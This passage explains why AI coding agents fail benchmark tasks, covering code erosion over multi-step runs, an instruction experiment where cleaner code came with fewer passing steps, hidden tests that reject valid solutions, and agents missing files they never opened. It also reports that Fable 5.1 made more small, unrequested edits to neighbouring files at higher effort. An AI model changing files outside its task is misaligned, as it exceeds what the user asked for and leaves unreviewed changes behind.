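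Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 human-written Python projects. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps. Yang and colleagues similarly found that models on ProgramBench tended to put everything in one file with long functions. This turns dependencies between functions into dependencies within one function, so the model doesn't have to search for callers. Those dependencies aren't necessarily easier to follow, since in the CORE benchmark models did much worse on functions with many conditions.

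The experiment with different instructions is evidence against the idea that eroded code causes the later failures. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid sloppy code, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps at which the model passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Cleaner code may help only in problems longer than these, which have three to eight steps, or the agent may have put effort into tidiness that it needed for correctness.

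### Failures with other causes

Some failed attempts contain no tracking error. When Anthropic reviewed Fable 5.1's failures on DeepSWE, it found that some solutions were as good as the reference solution or stricter (for example, they checked their inputs) but failed hidden tests written with a single solution in mind. Anthropic has an interest in this reading, and it doesn't say how many failures were of this kind.

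Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark fails any solution that changes a file outside the scope of the task, even if the change is helpful. Fable 5.1's score peaked at medium effort. With more effort, the model met more correctness requirements but also made more small, unrequested changes, such as a comment in a neighbouring file. An agent would therefore fail if it missed a dependency, such as a caller of `cap` that it should have updated, or if it improved a file that the task didn't cover.

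To count missed dependencies, researchers would have to compare each edit with a list of the places that needed to change. Paipuru's small experiment with CodeCompass comes close to this, because it recorded which of the necessary files an agent opened or edited. The whole application was only about 35,000 tokens, so it would have fitted easily in the model's context window. Claude Code missed files in that experiment because it never opened them.
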